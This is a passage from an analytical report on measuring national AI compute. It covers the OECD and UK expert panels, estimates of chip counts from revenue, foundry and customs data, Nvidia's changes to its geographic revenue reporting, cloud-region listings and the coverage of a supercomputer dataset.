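Still, nobody can calculate a national total from these figures. The company gave percentages without the budgets behind them and did not break them down by country. The figures cover its business customers but not any models it ran for itself. Spending is also an imperfect guide to computing power, because a dollar spent on renting accelerators buys far more FLOP/s than a dollar spent on ordinary processors. Since the company is anonymous, nobody outside the OECD can tell how typical its customers are or ask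 it for an update.

### Who leads the group now

The group has changed its name again, and it is unclear who chairs it. The OECD's *Diego Duichi*, a profile of a member from a policy institute, calls it the Expert Group on AI Compute, Efficiency and Resilience. The OECD's *Keith Strier* profile lists Strier as a senior vice president at AMD, an Nvidia competitor, and still describes him as a co-chair, but of the Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate.

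The profile is poor evidence that Strier remains in the post, because its description of his work matches the OECD's *Keith Strier* speaker page from his Nvidia years almost word for word. The OECD may have updated only his job title. Under the 2024 terms, a member who changes employer has to tell the Secretariat and the body that nominated them, which then decide whether the person should stay. They may have decided that Strier should stay, but the profile does not establish this.

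The role of OECD staff is clearer. According to *AI infrastructure and the green transition*, an event page from OMFIF, a think tank on central banking and finance, Caira leads the coordination of the OECD's analytical work on AI compute measurement, efficiency and resilience. The OECD lists hardware makers, cloud providers, large data centre operators and consulting firms among the participants, alongside officials and academics.

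### Britain's Future of Compute review

The UK government launched its own review in June 2022, to look at the country's computing needs and inform a long-term plan. Its chair was Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering at Cambridge and a vice president of research at Google. The UK government's *Independent expert panel appointed for Future of Compute Review* named four people to support him and to oversee the evidence:

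- **Anne Trefethen**, professor of scientific computing at Oxford, whose earlier career included a period at Thinking Machines, a supercomputer maker.
- **Graham Spittle**, dean of innovation at Edinburgh and until recently IBM's chief technology officer for Europe.
- **Shaheen Sayed**, head of technology for the consulting firm Accenture in the UK and Ireland.
- **Sue Daley**, director of technology and innovation at techUK, the industry's trade association.

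Three of the panel's five members, counting Ghahramani, held posts in companies or their trade association, and the other two had worked in the computer industry. Industry experience was more concentrated on the panel than in the OECD group. No panel member came from a company whose main business was designing AI chips, although Google designs them for its own data centres.

The panel built on a 2021 report on large-scale computing by the Government Office for Science and an analysis of AI researchers' needs by the Alan Turing Institute and Technopolis, a consultancy. It also gathered its own evidence and used the government's internal forecasts, which suggested that demand for cloud computing could be up to 1.8 times as large in 2032 as in 2022, and demand for high-performance computing up to 2.7 times. The panel admitted that the two categories gave an incomplete picture of the market.

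The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023) concluded that Britain was falling behind. It put the country's share of "global compute capacity" at 1.3% and placed it tenth in the world. Britain's fastest public machine, ARCHER2, ranked 28th, and the American machine Frontier was 56 times as powerful. Britain also had no dedicated public resource for AI and few accelerators in its national systems.

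The 1.3% figure is narrower than the panel's wording implies. It appears to be Britain's share of the combined speed of the Top500 machines, so it leaves out most commercial clouds and private clusters, including any that Ghahramani's employer ran in Britain. It also depends on adding up Linpack speeds; the OECD counted machines on the same list instead and gave Britain 3%. The figure is fair evidence that public supercomputers were short of money, but it is little help in estimating how much AI compute British companies could rent.

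The panel made ten recommendations. For AI, it wanted a public research resource with at least 3,000 top-specification accelerators by summer 2023. If all of them were H100s, their rated speed would be about 3.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. That was a large increase for British researchers, though xAI's Colossus had nearly 67 times as many chips two years later. The panel also called for an exascale machine (at least 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) by 2026. It proposed a national coordinating body whose tasks would include creating a framework for gathering evidence to "measure and monitor UK compute".

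The government acted quickly on the machines, announcing £900 million for exascale and AI computing alongside the report, according to techUK's *The UK's Future of Compute Review is published*. Later in the year, UKRI, the main public funder of research, began working with the government to deliver an AI Research Resource at sites in Bristol and Cambridge. techUK's *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan* credits the panel with bringing about that resource. One of the trade association's directors sat on the panel, so techUK is not a neutral judge, but the resource is close to what the panel had asked for.

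The exascale plan went less smoothly. TechUK (2025) complained of inconsistent policy over the previous year, when the project to build a machine in Edinburgh had halted. The panel had wanted a detailed roadmap by spring 2024, but the government didn't publish one until July 2025, backed by £1 billion. By then the government had also promised, in its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, to expand "sovereign compute capacity" at least twentyfold by 2030. Government Technology's *Compute roadmap to boost AI* describes this as a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, which the government runs with UKRI, Nvidia, HPE, Dell and Intel. On that reading, the target covers public research machines, and Britain could meet it without finding out how many accelerators the whole country has.

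### What the experts supplied

Much of the experts' contribution was to explain to governments how people use the machines. The OECD task force distinguished between "scaling up", which means buying a few large systems to train the most complex models, and "scaling out", which means buying many small ones for teaching and ordinary research. Thailand and Indonesia, for example, have put small AI clusters in several universities with government support. An official who saw only a national total in FLOP/s could easily miss this difference and buy one large system for students who needed fifty small ones. The task force also noted that a good laptop or workstation may be the right purchase for a junior researcher.

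The British panel warned that many scientific programs would need rewriting before they could make full use of an exascale machine, and it recommended paying for programmers as well as hardware. It also proposed building the machine in two phases, no more than two years apart, so that the second set of equipment would remain compatible with the first. A ministry that had never bought such a system might have discovered these problems only after signing the contract.

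Experts also drew attention to governments' neglect of AI compute. In the Atlantic Council's *Computing to win*, Strier and the economist Saurabh Mishra examined 40 national AI plans. The average plan had 23,202 words, of which 269 were about AI compute. They inferred that 98.8% of the content dealt with vision and only 1.2% with the infrastructure to carry it out. That inference goes too far, because the rest of a plan may also cover skills, data or funding. Still, few governments could fit a serious assessment of their computing needs into 269 words, which is about a page.

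Some of this knowledge could have come from outside companies. Matsuoka ran a public supercomputing centre, Trefethen had spent much of her career on scientific computing in universities, and Heim worked for a research organisation. They could have explained training clusters and software problems as well as anyone at Nvidia. Only companies could offer their own records of chips, customers and workloads, and the blueprint contains very little of these apart from one provider's percentages. Appointing industry experts as chairs improved the questions that governments asked, but it did not persuade many firms to share these records.

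### Choices of scope

The OECD group's first important choice was to leave out public clouds from companies such as AWS and Microsoft. VentureBeat reported that it would begin with supercomputers and data centres owned by government agencies, then turn to state-owned clouds. It would also omit military systems and edge devices, meaning phones, cameras, vehicles and other machines outside data centres. An immediate difficulty was whether to count mixed arrangements. Saudi Aramco, a state-owned oil company, had just formed a partnership with Google Cloud that might bring AI services to Saudi businesses.

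Strier explained that public cloud capacity was hard to assign to a country because the service has no borders. He suggested instead tracking governments' reliance on the cloud through their national plans, their partnerships with providers and the work they intended to run there. Those indicators would show what a government intended to do, but not how many accelerators were on its territory. Assigning cloud capacity to a country is much less difficult when counting by where the hardware is located than by who has access to it.

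The exclusion spared cloud providers a request for sensitive figures. The published documents contain no evidence that any company asked to be excluded, and by 2023 the group's proposed indicators included private cloud providers. The simplest explanation is that the group started with the machines whose owners were most likely to answer.

Leaving out edge devices was a better decision. Strier cited a prediction that 80% of AI compute would move outside data centres within a few years, which would have made a count of data centres nearly useless. He still excluded edge devices because measuring trillions of them was impractical. The enormous growth of AI data centres since then suggests that he was right to focus on them and that the prediction was wrong.

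Strier's influence is easiest to see in the blueprint's structure. He and Mishra had recommended that governments write national AI compute plans with sections on "capacity, effectiveness, and resilience", and the OECD organised its advice under the same three headings two years later. Strier may have taken the idea from the group's early discussions rather than inventing it. The headings turned a measurement project into a planning guide, with advice on skills, laws, supply chains and the environment. Ministers need such advice, but it took up time and pages in a project that had not yet worked out how to count a country's chips.

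At the time, Strier also led Nvidia's AI Nations Initiative, which helped governments acquire AI infrastructure, so his employer stood to gain if more governments planned for it. But the blueprint advises governments to assess their needs before they invest, and to consider partnerships with cloud providers and cheap equipment for students alongside supercomputers, so it does not read like a sales document.

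Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues criticised the British review for a different omission. Their *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, which GovAI (2023) published in full, argued that the panel had no adequate strategy for ensuring responsible use of compute. The panel had given the risks of compute-intensive AI one short paragraph, they complained, and had made no practical recommendations for addressing them. They wanted the government to make AI companies report their training runs, which would have required a kind of measurement that neither inquiry attempted. Industry affiliation does not explain this disagreement very well, since one of the five signatories worked at OpenAI.

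The OECD group never settled which compute counts as domestic. In his founding note, Strier wrote that the task force would need to consider whether compute owned by a foreign company or located in another country qualifies. The blueprint repeats the passage almost unchanged, but with "policy makers" in place of the task force.

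## What chip designers and foundries can report

The number of accelerators in a country at the end of a year, K₁, depends on the number a year earlier, K₀, and on what happened in between:

K₁ = K₀ + D + I − E − R

D is the number of new chips delivered to the country, I the number of used chips that owners brought in from abroad, E the number they sent abroad, and R the number they retired. Chip designers and foundries can help estimate D, but they usually lose track of a chip after delivery. I and E cancel out for the world as a whole, which is one reason estimates of the world's stock are much better than estimates of any one country's.

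Retired chips have little effect on the total stock while sales are growing quickly. Suppose yearly deliveries are 100,000, 200,000, 400,000 and 800,000 chips. Scrapping all the chips from the first year would reduce the stock of 1.5 million by less than 7%. If the same deliveries came in the opposite order, scrapping the first year's chips would reduce the stock by more than half. Epoch AI does not deduct retirements from its world total, which is reasonable given how fast sales have grown. A country that bought heavily several years ago and then stopped would have to deduct them.

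### From revenue to chip counts

Designers know how many chips they have sold, but most publish only revenue. Analysts must estimate the number sold from that revenue, and the price per chip is usually the least certain input.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales database starts with Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data centre computing equipment. It subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, divides the rest among chip models using management's comments to investors, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. For example, it attributes about $126 billion in revenue up to October 2025 to the H100 and H200, the main chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation. That is 4.2 million chips at an average price of $30,000, or 5 million at $25,000.

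Figures from Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the company's shipments outside China by October 2025 at 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips. This allowed a rare check on Epoch AI's model, which gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The two errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips but not in computing power, because a Blackwell is much faster than a Hopper. Huang stated the Blackwell figure as 6 million because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so a statistical office that took it as the number of chips would have doubled the count.

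Other designers disclose different things, so the method varies:

| Designer | Starting figure | How Epoch AI gets a chip count |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Revenue from its AI chips, above $5 billion in 2024 but seldom reported separately | Divides estimated revenue by estimated prices for each model |
| Google | Broadcom's revenue from AI chips | Estimates Google's share, then divides by an estimated price per TPU |
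| Amazon | Its statement in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed" | Uses the number almost unchanged |
| Huawei | Analysts' estimates of production | Combines them, giving most weight to the most detailed |
| Cambricon | Units sold, from its annual report | Subtracts small chips meant for other devices |

Cambricon, a Chinese designer, reported selling 117,436 units in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that about 7,200 of these were small chips for use outside data centres, which leaves roughly 110,000 accelerators. If that estimate were off by half, the total would change by only about 3%. Huawei is a far larger producer but does not publish a unit count. Estimates for Huawei in the same year ranged from 200,000 chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 805,000, according to SemiAnalysis. The department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's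 supply chain. A published unit count from Huawei would reduce this uncertainty more than further price estimates would.

Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from about two thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Its past corrections suggest that these ranges are not too wide. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a January 2026 update raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36%, but the estimated number of chips by only 5%, because the group had learned that Google moved to newer models faster than assumed. In March, after Amazon's disclosure, it cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million.

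Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's AI compute at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. More than half of that was sold in 2025. The sales database omits Meta's and Microsoft's own chips and those of several smaller designers, which Epoch AI thinks likely make up less than 10% of the world total.

The figure of 20 million must already be far too low for December 2026. Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, bringing its total for nine months to about $272 billion. Its data centre revenue for the whole period from February 2022 to October 2025 was about $309 billion, and newer chips generally provide more computing power per dollar. Calculating a country's share of the world total requires national data from the same date.

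### Chips that their designers do not sell

Google keeps most of its TPUs, so its accounts show cloud revenue and capital spending, whereas Nvidia's show chip sales. Broadcom has the closest thing to a sales record for TPUs, since it does their physical design, orders them from TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google.

Broadcom does not separately report its revenue from Google's custom accelerators, so Epoch AI estimates it. Broadcom earned roughly $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025. About 65% of that came from custom accelerators, and perhaps 90% of the custom accelerator revenue came from Google, for a total of about $12 billion. To estimate the price per chip, Epoch AI adds up the estimated costs of silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then accounts for Broadcom's profit margin. For example, a chip that costs Broadcom $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 at a 60% gross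 margin ($5,000 ÷ 0.4).

The number of chips then depends heavily on the mix of models. At the estimated prices, $12 billion would buy about 2.9 million of the cheaper TPUv6e or 1 million of the more powerful TPUv7. Google bought some of each, and outsiders have to infer the proportions from launch dates and conversations with people in the industry.

Amazon's chips are even harder to trace through revenue, because Amazon owns their designer, Annapurna Labs, and pays outside design firms comparatively little. Epoch AI relied on satellite images and company statements about two large sites, then guessed what share of all Trainium2 chips those sites held. Its estimate of 2.5 million chips was about 1.8 times the number Amazon later disclosed.

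Google and Amazon are too large to leave out. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about 25% of all AI compute sold since 2022 to Google. Around three quarters of that is TPUs, which makes Google's TPUs about 19% of the total. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips are equivalent to a little over 900,000 H100s, or nearly 5%. Together, chips that the two companies had made for themselves account for close to a quarter of the AI compute in the data.

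Statistics in dollars also understate the computing capacity of these chips. Trainium2 has about two thirds of the H100's rated speed. It costs Amazon around $4,000, according to an analyst estimate that Epoch AI cites, while an H100 sells for over $20,000. For the same rated speed, Amazon's chips would count for less than a third as much as Nvidia's in spending data.

### Billing address, headquarters and physical location

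Even a perfect count of chips sold would have to be divided among countries. Nvidia's annual and quarterly filings include a table of revenue by country, but it is a poor guide to where the chips are, as the figures for Singapore show.

Until late 2025, Nvidia broke down its revenue by customers' billing address. In the financial year to 26 January 2025, Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18% of the total, second only to the United States. Those figures appear in a Financial Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026). Many customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices, but products shipped there made up less than 2% of revenue. Treating billing addresses as delivery locations would have overstated deliveries to Singapore at least ninefold and understated them elsewhere.

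In November 2025, Nvidia began reporting revenue by the country where each customer has its headquarters, and Singapore no longer had its own entry in the revenue table. Nvidia explained that customers often centralise billing in one place while the products go to another, and that headquarters gave a more representative picture. A year later, some commentators claimed that the company had given no reason for the change. News Made Clear's *Did Singapore disappear from Nvidia's revenue table without explanation?* (2026) found that this was false, but that the change had made the older figures harder to follow.

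Nvidia recalculated earlier periods, so its revenue for the quarter to 27 July 2025 can be compared by customers' billing address and by the location of their headquarters. Singapore accounted for 22% of revenue, or about $10.3 billion, by billing address. All countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for only $959 million by headquarters. At least nine tenths of the revenue billed to Singapore must therefore have come from customers with headquarters in those three places.

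A third figure for Singapore, the $104 billion in the title of the Slashdot article, is the revenue Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary earned from outside customers in the year to January 2026. The subsidiary sells worldwide, so this revenue is no better a guide to where the chips are than a billing address.

Nvidia's filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026 still uses headquarters:

| Headquarters of direct customers | Revenue | Share |
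|---|---|---|
| United States | $60.1 billion | 62% |
| Taiwan | $27.0 billion | 28% |
| China, including Hong Kong | $7.9 billion | 8% |
| All other countries | $1.3 billion | 1% |

These shares cannot show where the chips went, since the last 1% would have to cover Europe, Japan, India and the Gulf states. They are also a poor guide to ownership, because Nvidia's direct customers include manufacturers that build servers for other firms, and several of the largest are Taiwanese. If a Taiwanese manufacturer buys accelerators for a machine that an American cloud provider will install in Finland, Nvidia attributes the revenue to Taiwan. Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping location may differ from the direct customer's headquarters.

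NVIDIA used to publish an estimate of where data centre equipment bought by Taiwanese customers ended up. It has stopped, according to PlayGround.ru's *Выручка NVIDIA от тайваньских клиентов достигла $30 млрд за квартал*, a Russian news item. The item reports sales to those customers of $30 billion in a quarter, more than 25% of all revenue, which fits the quarter to October 2026. The discontinued estimate was probably more useful than the table for locating chips.

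Nvidia can evidently estimate shipments by country, because it did so for Singapore. A government could reasonably ask for the same figure for its own territory. This would be a much better guide to where chips are than revenue by billing address or headquarters, but a shipping address may still belong to a server factory or a distributor. Chips can also move after delivery. American authorities have been investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips, helped smuggle them into China.

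### Estimating who owns the chips

Epoch AI has tried to identify the final owners of the chips rather than the direct customers. The *Methodology* for its ownership database relies on Nvidia's statements that about half of its data centre revenue comes from its largest four or five customers, and uses financial analysts' estimates to divide that half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI adjusts the shares where they conflict with the companies' capital spending. For example, it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue for 2025 from about 11% to 13% because Meta's total spending was growing so quickly.

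The method assumes that Nvidia's statements include chips that these companies bought through server makers, which is very likely, since direct sales alone could hardly reach half of the revenue. The group assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon. This will stop working for TPUs as Broadcom begins selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

Epoch AI estimates that the five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, so the United States would have at least 71% if compute were assigned by the owner's nationality. The figure does not help with the territorial test, because a chip that Microsoft owns counts as Microsoft's whether it is in Virginia or Norway. For a smaller country, most locally owned chips would be in the remainder, which Epoch AI labels "Other". Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that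 it has no definitive breakdown of that category. The database also does not explicitly model chips smuggled into China.

Owning chips is also different from using them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) announced separate estimates of the compute that five leading AI developers, including OpenAI, use for research, training and inference. The estimates are for companies, not countries.

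### Customs data, export licences and industry statistics

Customs records cover the goods themselves, so they avoid the problem of billing addresses. But the international codes they use don't separate accelerators from ordinary processors, parts and servers. An accelerator may cross a border as a processor (code 8542.31), as a computer part (8473.30) or inside a complete machine (8471.50, among others). An unusually high average value per machine suggests AI servers, but it does not identify the chips inside.

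Customs declarations usually contain more detail than the published tables, including the importer and a description of the goods. A country that makes no accelerators or AI servers has to import them all, so its customs service could get a fairly good count by asking importers for the model and number of chips. This may be the cheapest option for many governments. It would work less well inside the European Union, where goods move between member states without customs declarations, and it would miss domestic deliveries in countries that build servers.

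Export licences can be more precise, because an American exporter that needs one has to tell the Commerce Department what it wants to ship, how much, and to whom. But licences cover only controlled chips and destinations, the government generally keeps applications confidential, and a licence permits a sale without showing that it took place. In August 2025, the US government licensed Nvidia to ship some H20 chips to certain customers in China. Nvidia's revenue under those licences was only about $60 million, compared with total revenue of tens of billions of dollars a quarter. An office that counted licensed quantities as deliveries could badly overstate China's stock of chips.

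The semiconductor industry also runs its own statistical service, World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a non-profit organisation whose member companies report their sales to it every month. WSTS publishes totals by product type and region, which trade associations and investors treat as the standard market figures. Competing companies are evidently willing to give sensitive sales figures to a common body if it publishes only totals.

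WSTS designed its statistics to describe the chip market, however, and they are of little use for counting a country's AI compute. Its broad public categories, such as logic and memory, combine accelerators with many other chips, and its regions can be as large as the Americas or Asia Pacific. The figures are mostly in dollars and record the sale of a chip, often to an equipment manufacturer, rather than the later sale of a server. WSTS could add a category for data centre accelerators and record units as well as value. That would greatly improve the world total, but dividing it among countries would still require data from further down the supply chain.

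### What a foundry knows

A foundry can count chips before anyone has priced or sold them. It makes them on slices of silicon called wafers. The number of finished accelerators is the number of wafers, multiplied by the number of chips that fit on each wafer and by the share of chips that work, then divided by the number of chips in each accelerator.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a designer orders 1,000 wafers with room for 60 large chips each, and 70% of the chips work. The 42,000 working chips are enough for 42,000 accelerators if each uses one, but only 21,000 if each uses two, as Blackwell does. TSMC would not need to estimate any of the real figures, but foundries closely guard the share of chips that work because it reveals their costs.

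Packaging provides a second count. Most leading accelerators need an advanced process that mounts processors and memory side by side, and TSMC's version, called CoWoS, has often been in short supply. Few other products need this kind of packaging, so its output is a better indicator of accelerator production than wafer output, much of which goes into phones and ordinary computers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components estimates how much of the world's advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS capacity went into chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

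This approach works particularly well for custom chips, because a foundry has to make them even if no one sells them afterwards. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used packaging allocations to forecast that TSMC would produce about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Epoch AI considers this consistent with Amazon's later total of 1.4 million for all years. The estimate from data centres was much further off. One success does not prove that the method is reliable. Packaging also happens well before a server goes into service, so chips in a foundry's December count may not start running until the following spring.

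To help locate chips, a foundry can report which company ordered a chip, where it sent the chip next, and sometimes which firm the order was ultimately for. Broadcom orders TPUs from TSMC, for example, but TSMC presumably knows that the chips are for Google. The next stop is usually a packaging or assembly plant. After that, the foundry relies on its customers for information, so it cannot independently report which country a finished accelerator is in.

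Export controls have given foundries reasons to learn more about their customers. In January 2025, the Commerce Department tightened the checks it expected from foundries and packaging companies that handle advanced chips. These checks focus on who designed a chip and whether it exceeds certain technical limits. They can help stop a restricted company from ordering chips through a front company, but they do not record which data centre each chip ends up in.

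### The questionnaire of 2021

The US government has asked the whole semiconductor supply chain for this kind of data once. In September 2021, during a chip shortage that had stopped car production lines, the Commerce Department published a questionnaire for chip designers, manufacturers, suppliers, distributors and users. It gave them about six weeks, until 8 November, to reply.

The department asked each producer which types of chip it made and with which manufacturing processes, what it had sold since 2019, and which products had the largest backlogs. It also asked where the company made and packaged those products, how much stock it held, and how long customers had to wait. For each product, it asked for the three largest customers and each customer's share of sales.

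Replies were voluntary, but Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said she would compel companies to reply if they did not cooperate. Officials mentioned the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president broad powers over industry, as one way to do so. The questionnaire alarmed politicians and companies in Taiwan and South Korea, who feared that trade secrets could reach American competitors.

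The department received more than 150 responses, including from nearly every major chip producer. TSMC said its response disclosed no data about specific customers. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two large South Korean memory makers, reportedly left sensitive customer information out of theirs. The department did not go on to compel disclosure.

The replies were good enough for the department's purpose. In January 2022, it reported that the typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021, and that the main bottleneck was a lack of factory capacity. It could reach those conclusions without knowing who had bought what. Counting national AI compute requires more, because the first step in tracing a chip from the foundry to a country is knowing the customer's name, which TSMC withheld. Even complete answers would have traced chips only as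 far as the direct customer, since the department asked where companies made and packaged their chips but not where buyers finally installed them.

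## Counting from public listings, satellite images and open records

Researchers can learn a good deal about a country's AI compute without surveying companies. Cloud providers have to tell customers which chips they can rent and where. Many owners of large machines announce them, and a data centre that draws 100 MW usually has cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Counts from these sources are cheap and easy to check, but they all miss much of the world's capacity, and the one the OECD uses doesn't record quantities.

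### Listing what cloud customers can rent

A customer who rents a machine from Amazon or Alibaba has to pick a cloud region, which usually takes its name from a nearby city, and can see which machines that region offers. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, used this information to map the AI compute on offer in October 2023. Their pilot had four steps:

1. They listed every region of six large providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) from the providers' websites and customer interfaces. This gave 187 regions in 39 economies.
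2. For each region, they recorded whether customers could rent each of five Nvidia GPUs: the V100 of 2017, the A100 of 2020, the H100, and the A800 and H800, which Nvidia made for China.
3. They treated the A100 and H100 as suitable for training advanced models, and the V100 as more suitable for running finished ones.
4. They added up the regions in each country and classed the country by the best chip on offer there.

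They found GPUs in 101 regions across 30 economies. Seventeen of those economies had training-grade chips, and the other 13 had only V100s. No provider offered the A800 or H800. The table gives the results for a few countries.

| Country | Cloud regions | With any of the GPUs | With H100s | With A100s | With V100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | 8 | 18 | 17 |
| China (mainland) | 36 | 27 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
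| Japan | 9 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mexico | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Finland | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 39 economies | 187 | 101 | 9 | 48 | 81 |

The OECD reports that 13 of its member countries hosted compute suitable for training. Four more had chips suitable only for running models; judging by the country figures, these were Chile, Mexico, Switzerland and Turkey. The other members had neither from these providers. The OECD also counts 101 regions in its member countries, of which 52 had GPUs. The worldwide number of regions with GPUs is also 101, but this is a coincidence.

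The researchers published their figures country by country, so readers can check them. For example, their EU total of 34 regions is five more than the sum of the member states' entries. Norway, Switzerland and Turkey together have exactly five regions, so the total probably includes them by mistake.

### The automated version

The OECD adopted the method in a working paper by Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, and has since automated the data collection. A program now queries each provider's application programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to look up and order machines. The program retrieves the provider's availability zones (subdivisions of a region, each with one or more data centres), then the machines for rent in each zone and the GPU model in each machine.

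The OECD sorts the chips into four tiers:

- **Tier 1** can train, fine-tune and run models. (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a task.)
- **Tier 2** can fine-tune and run them.
- **Tier 3** can only run them.
- **Tier 4** is unsuitable for AI work.

The OECD assigns each zone the tier of its best chip and puts zones without GPUs in a separate category. It then counts the zones by country and calculates the share in each tier.

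The automated count includes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, whereas the researchers left custom chips out of the pilot for practical reasons. It covers Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Exoscale, a small European provider, but not yet Huawei, Oracle or CoreWeave. A change in a country's figures since the pilot could therefore come from the change in providers, the smaller unit of counting or the new chip categories, rather than from new capacity.

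The boundaries between tiers also need regular revision. From 2019 to 2021, V100s supplied more than 90% of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' data on AI supercomputers. By 2023, the Oxford researchers no longer counted the V100 as a training chip. The A100 is now six years old but shares the OECD's top tier with Nvidia's much newer B300. The OECD's list also puts Google's TPU v3 in both of the top two tiers.

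### Eight chips or 80,000

The OECD counts a zone with eight H100s and a zone with 80,000 as one Tier 1 zone each. Eight H100s make up a single server, with a combined rating of about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The larger zone is rated at about 7.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 10,000 times as much.

National percentages of cloud zones can further distort comparisons of AI compute. Suppose country A has one zone with eight H100s, while country B has ten zones, four with 20,000 H100s each and six without GPUs. Country A has 100% of its zones in Tier 1 and country B has 40%. If B opened another zone for ordinary web hosting, its percentage would fall even though its AI compute stayed the same. The OECD also publishes counts of GPU models, but these are counts of the zones that offer each model, not of chips.

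The researchers tried to fill this gap by interviewing ten experts, three of whom worked for large cloud providers. None was willing or able to give a number. According to Lehdonvirta and colleagues, cloud companies treat the quantity of GPUs in each region as highly confidential. The experts said that some regions have so few GPUs that only a limited number of customers can use them, and they generally expected American regions to have more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere. If that is right, counting regions understates the American lead. In the pilot, China had 27 GPU regions and the United States had 22, but in Pilz and colleagues' data for March 2025, China's machines together had only about a fifth as much computing power as American ones.

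The listings also cover only public clouds, which the OECD's expert group had left out of its first plan in 2021. In Finland, for example, the pilot found one cloud region with no GPUs, but LUMI, a European public supercomputer in the Finnish town of Kajaani, has 11,912 AMD GPUs. The count would also miss private clusters and chips that a cloud provider keeps for its own models. A chip that is missing from the listings may still be in the country. Time made this point about the pilot's finding of no H100s in China, where smugglers were selling them.

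Listings are better evidence of what people can rent. For instance, a hospital that has to keep patients' data in the country can check whether any large provider offers it a suitable chip locally. Providers have good reason to keep the information accurate, because customers order from it. The listings also identify the operator, so researchers can sort them by the operator's nationality. The Decoder reports that in the later count of nine providers, American companies ran 87 of the regions with AI accelerators, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

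### Searching for supercomputers

The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* records quantities. It counts a machine as an AI supercomputer if it uses AI chips, is on a single campus, and had at least 1% of the speed of the world's leading AI machine when it started up. This threshold rises over time, so a machine fast enough to qualify in 2020 might be too slow to qualify if it started up in 2025.

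Pilz and colleagues began with existing lists such as Top500 and ran automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day blocks. The searches returned more than 20,000 web pages. A language model extracted the names of machines from these pages, and removing duplicates left about 2,500 possible systems. The researchers then searched by hand for each machine's chips, owner, location and starting date. The full dataset came to 825 entries. For the country analysis, they excluded planned systems, likely duplicates, doubtful cases and machines below the threshold, which left 470.

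American machines made up about 75% of the computing power in March 2025 and Chinese machines about 15%. At 16-bit precision, the American total was 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s and the Chinese total 1.9 × 10²⁰, a ratio of nearly five to one. In H100-equivalents, the totals were 850,000 and 110,000, or nearly eight to one. The ratios differ because the study converts each machine to H100-equivalents using the fastest precision it has a figure for, down to 8 bits. Using that precision nearly doubles the American total in FLOP/s but raises the Chinese one by only about 15%. Perhaps many Chinese chips have no faster 8-bit mode, or their owners published only a 16-bit figure.

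### How the researchers estimated their coverage

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Nobody has a complete list to compare with theirs, so they used four partial ones:

| Comparison | Share in the dataset |
|---|---|
| Estimated production of the main AI chips | About 10% overall, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs |
| Chips that eight large companies reportedly owned | About 15% overall, with 43% for Meta and none for Apple |
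| An estimate of China's total 16-bit speed by IDC, a market research firm | Between 10% and 20% at the end of each year from 2020 to 2024 |
| The 25 largest known training runs | A confirmed or plausible machine for about half |

These estimates are rough. The dataset has 830,000 H100s and H200s, while public estimates of production up to the end of 2024 range from 2.5 million to 4.5 million. The dataset therefore covers between 18% and 33% of these chips. The study gives 20–37%, slightly more than its own figures support. For TPUs, the researchers had only a report that Google probably made 2 million in 2023, which they doubled to include 2024.

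The overall figure of 10% also counts all chips equally. The dataset covers H100s much better than slower chips such as the H20, so it probably captured a larger share of total computing power than of chips. The result for training runs is less useful for judging overall coverage, because companies publicise their largest machines more than their ordinary ones. Together, the checks make 10–20% a reasonable estimate of coverage worldwide, but not in every country.

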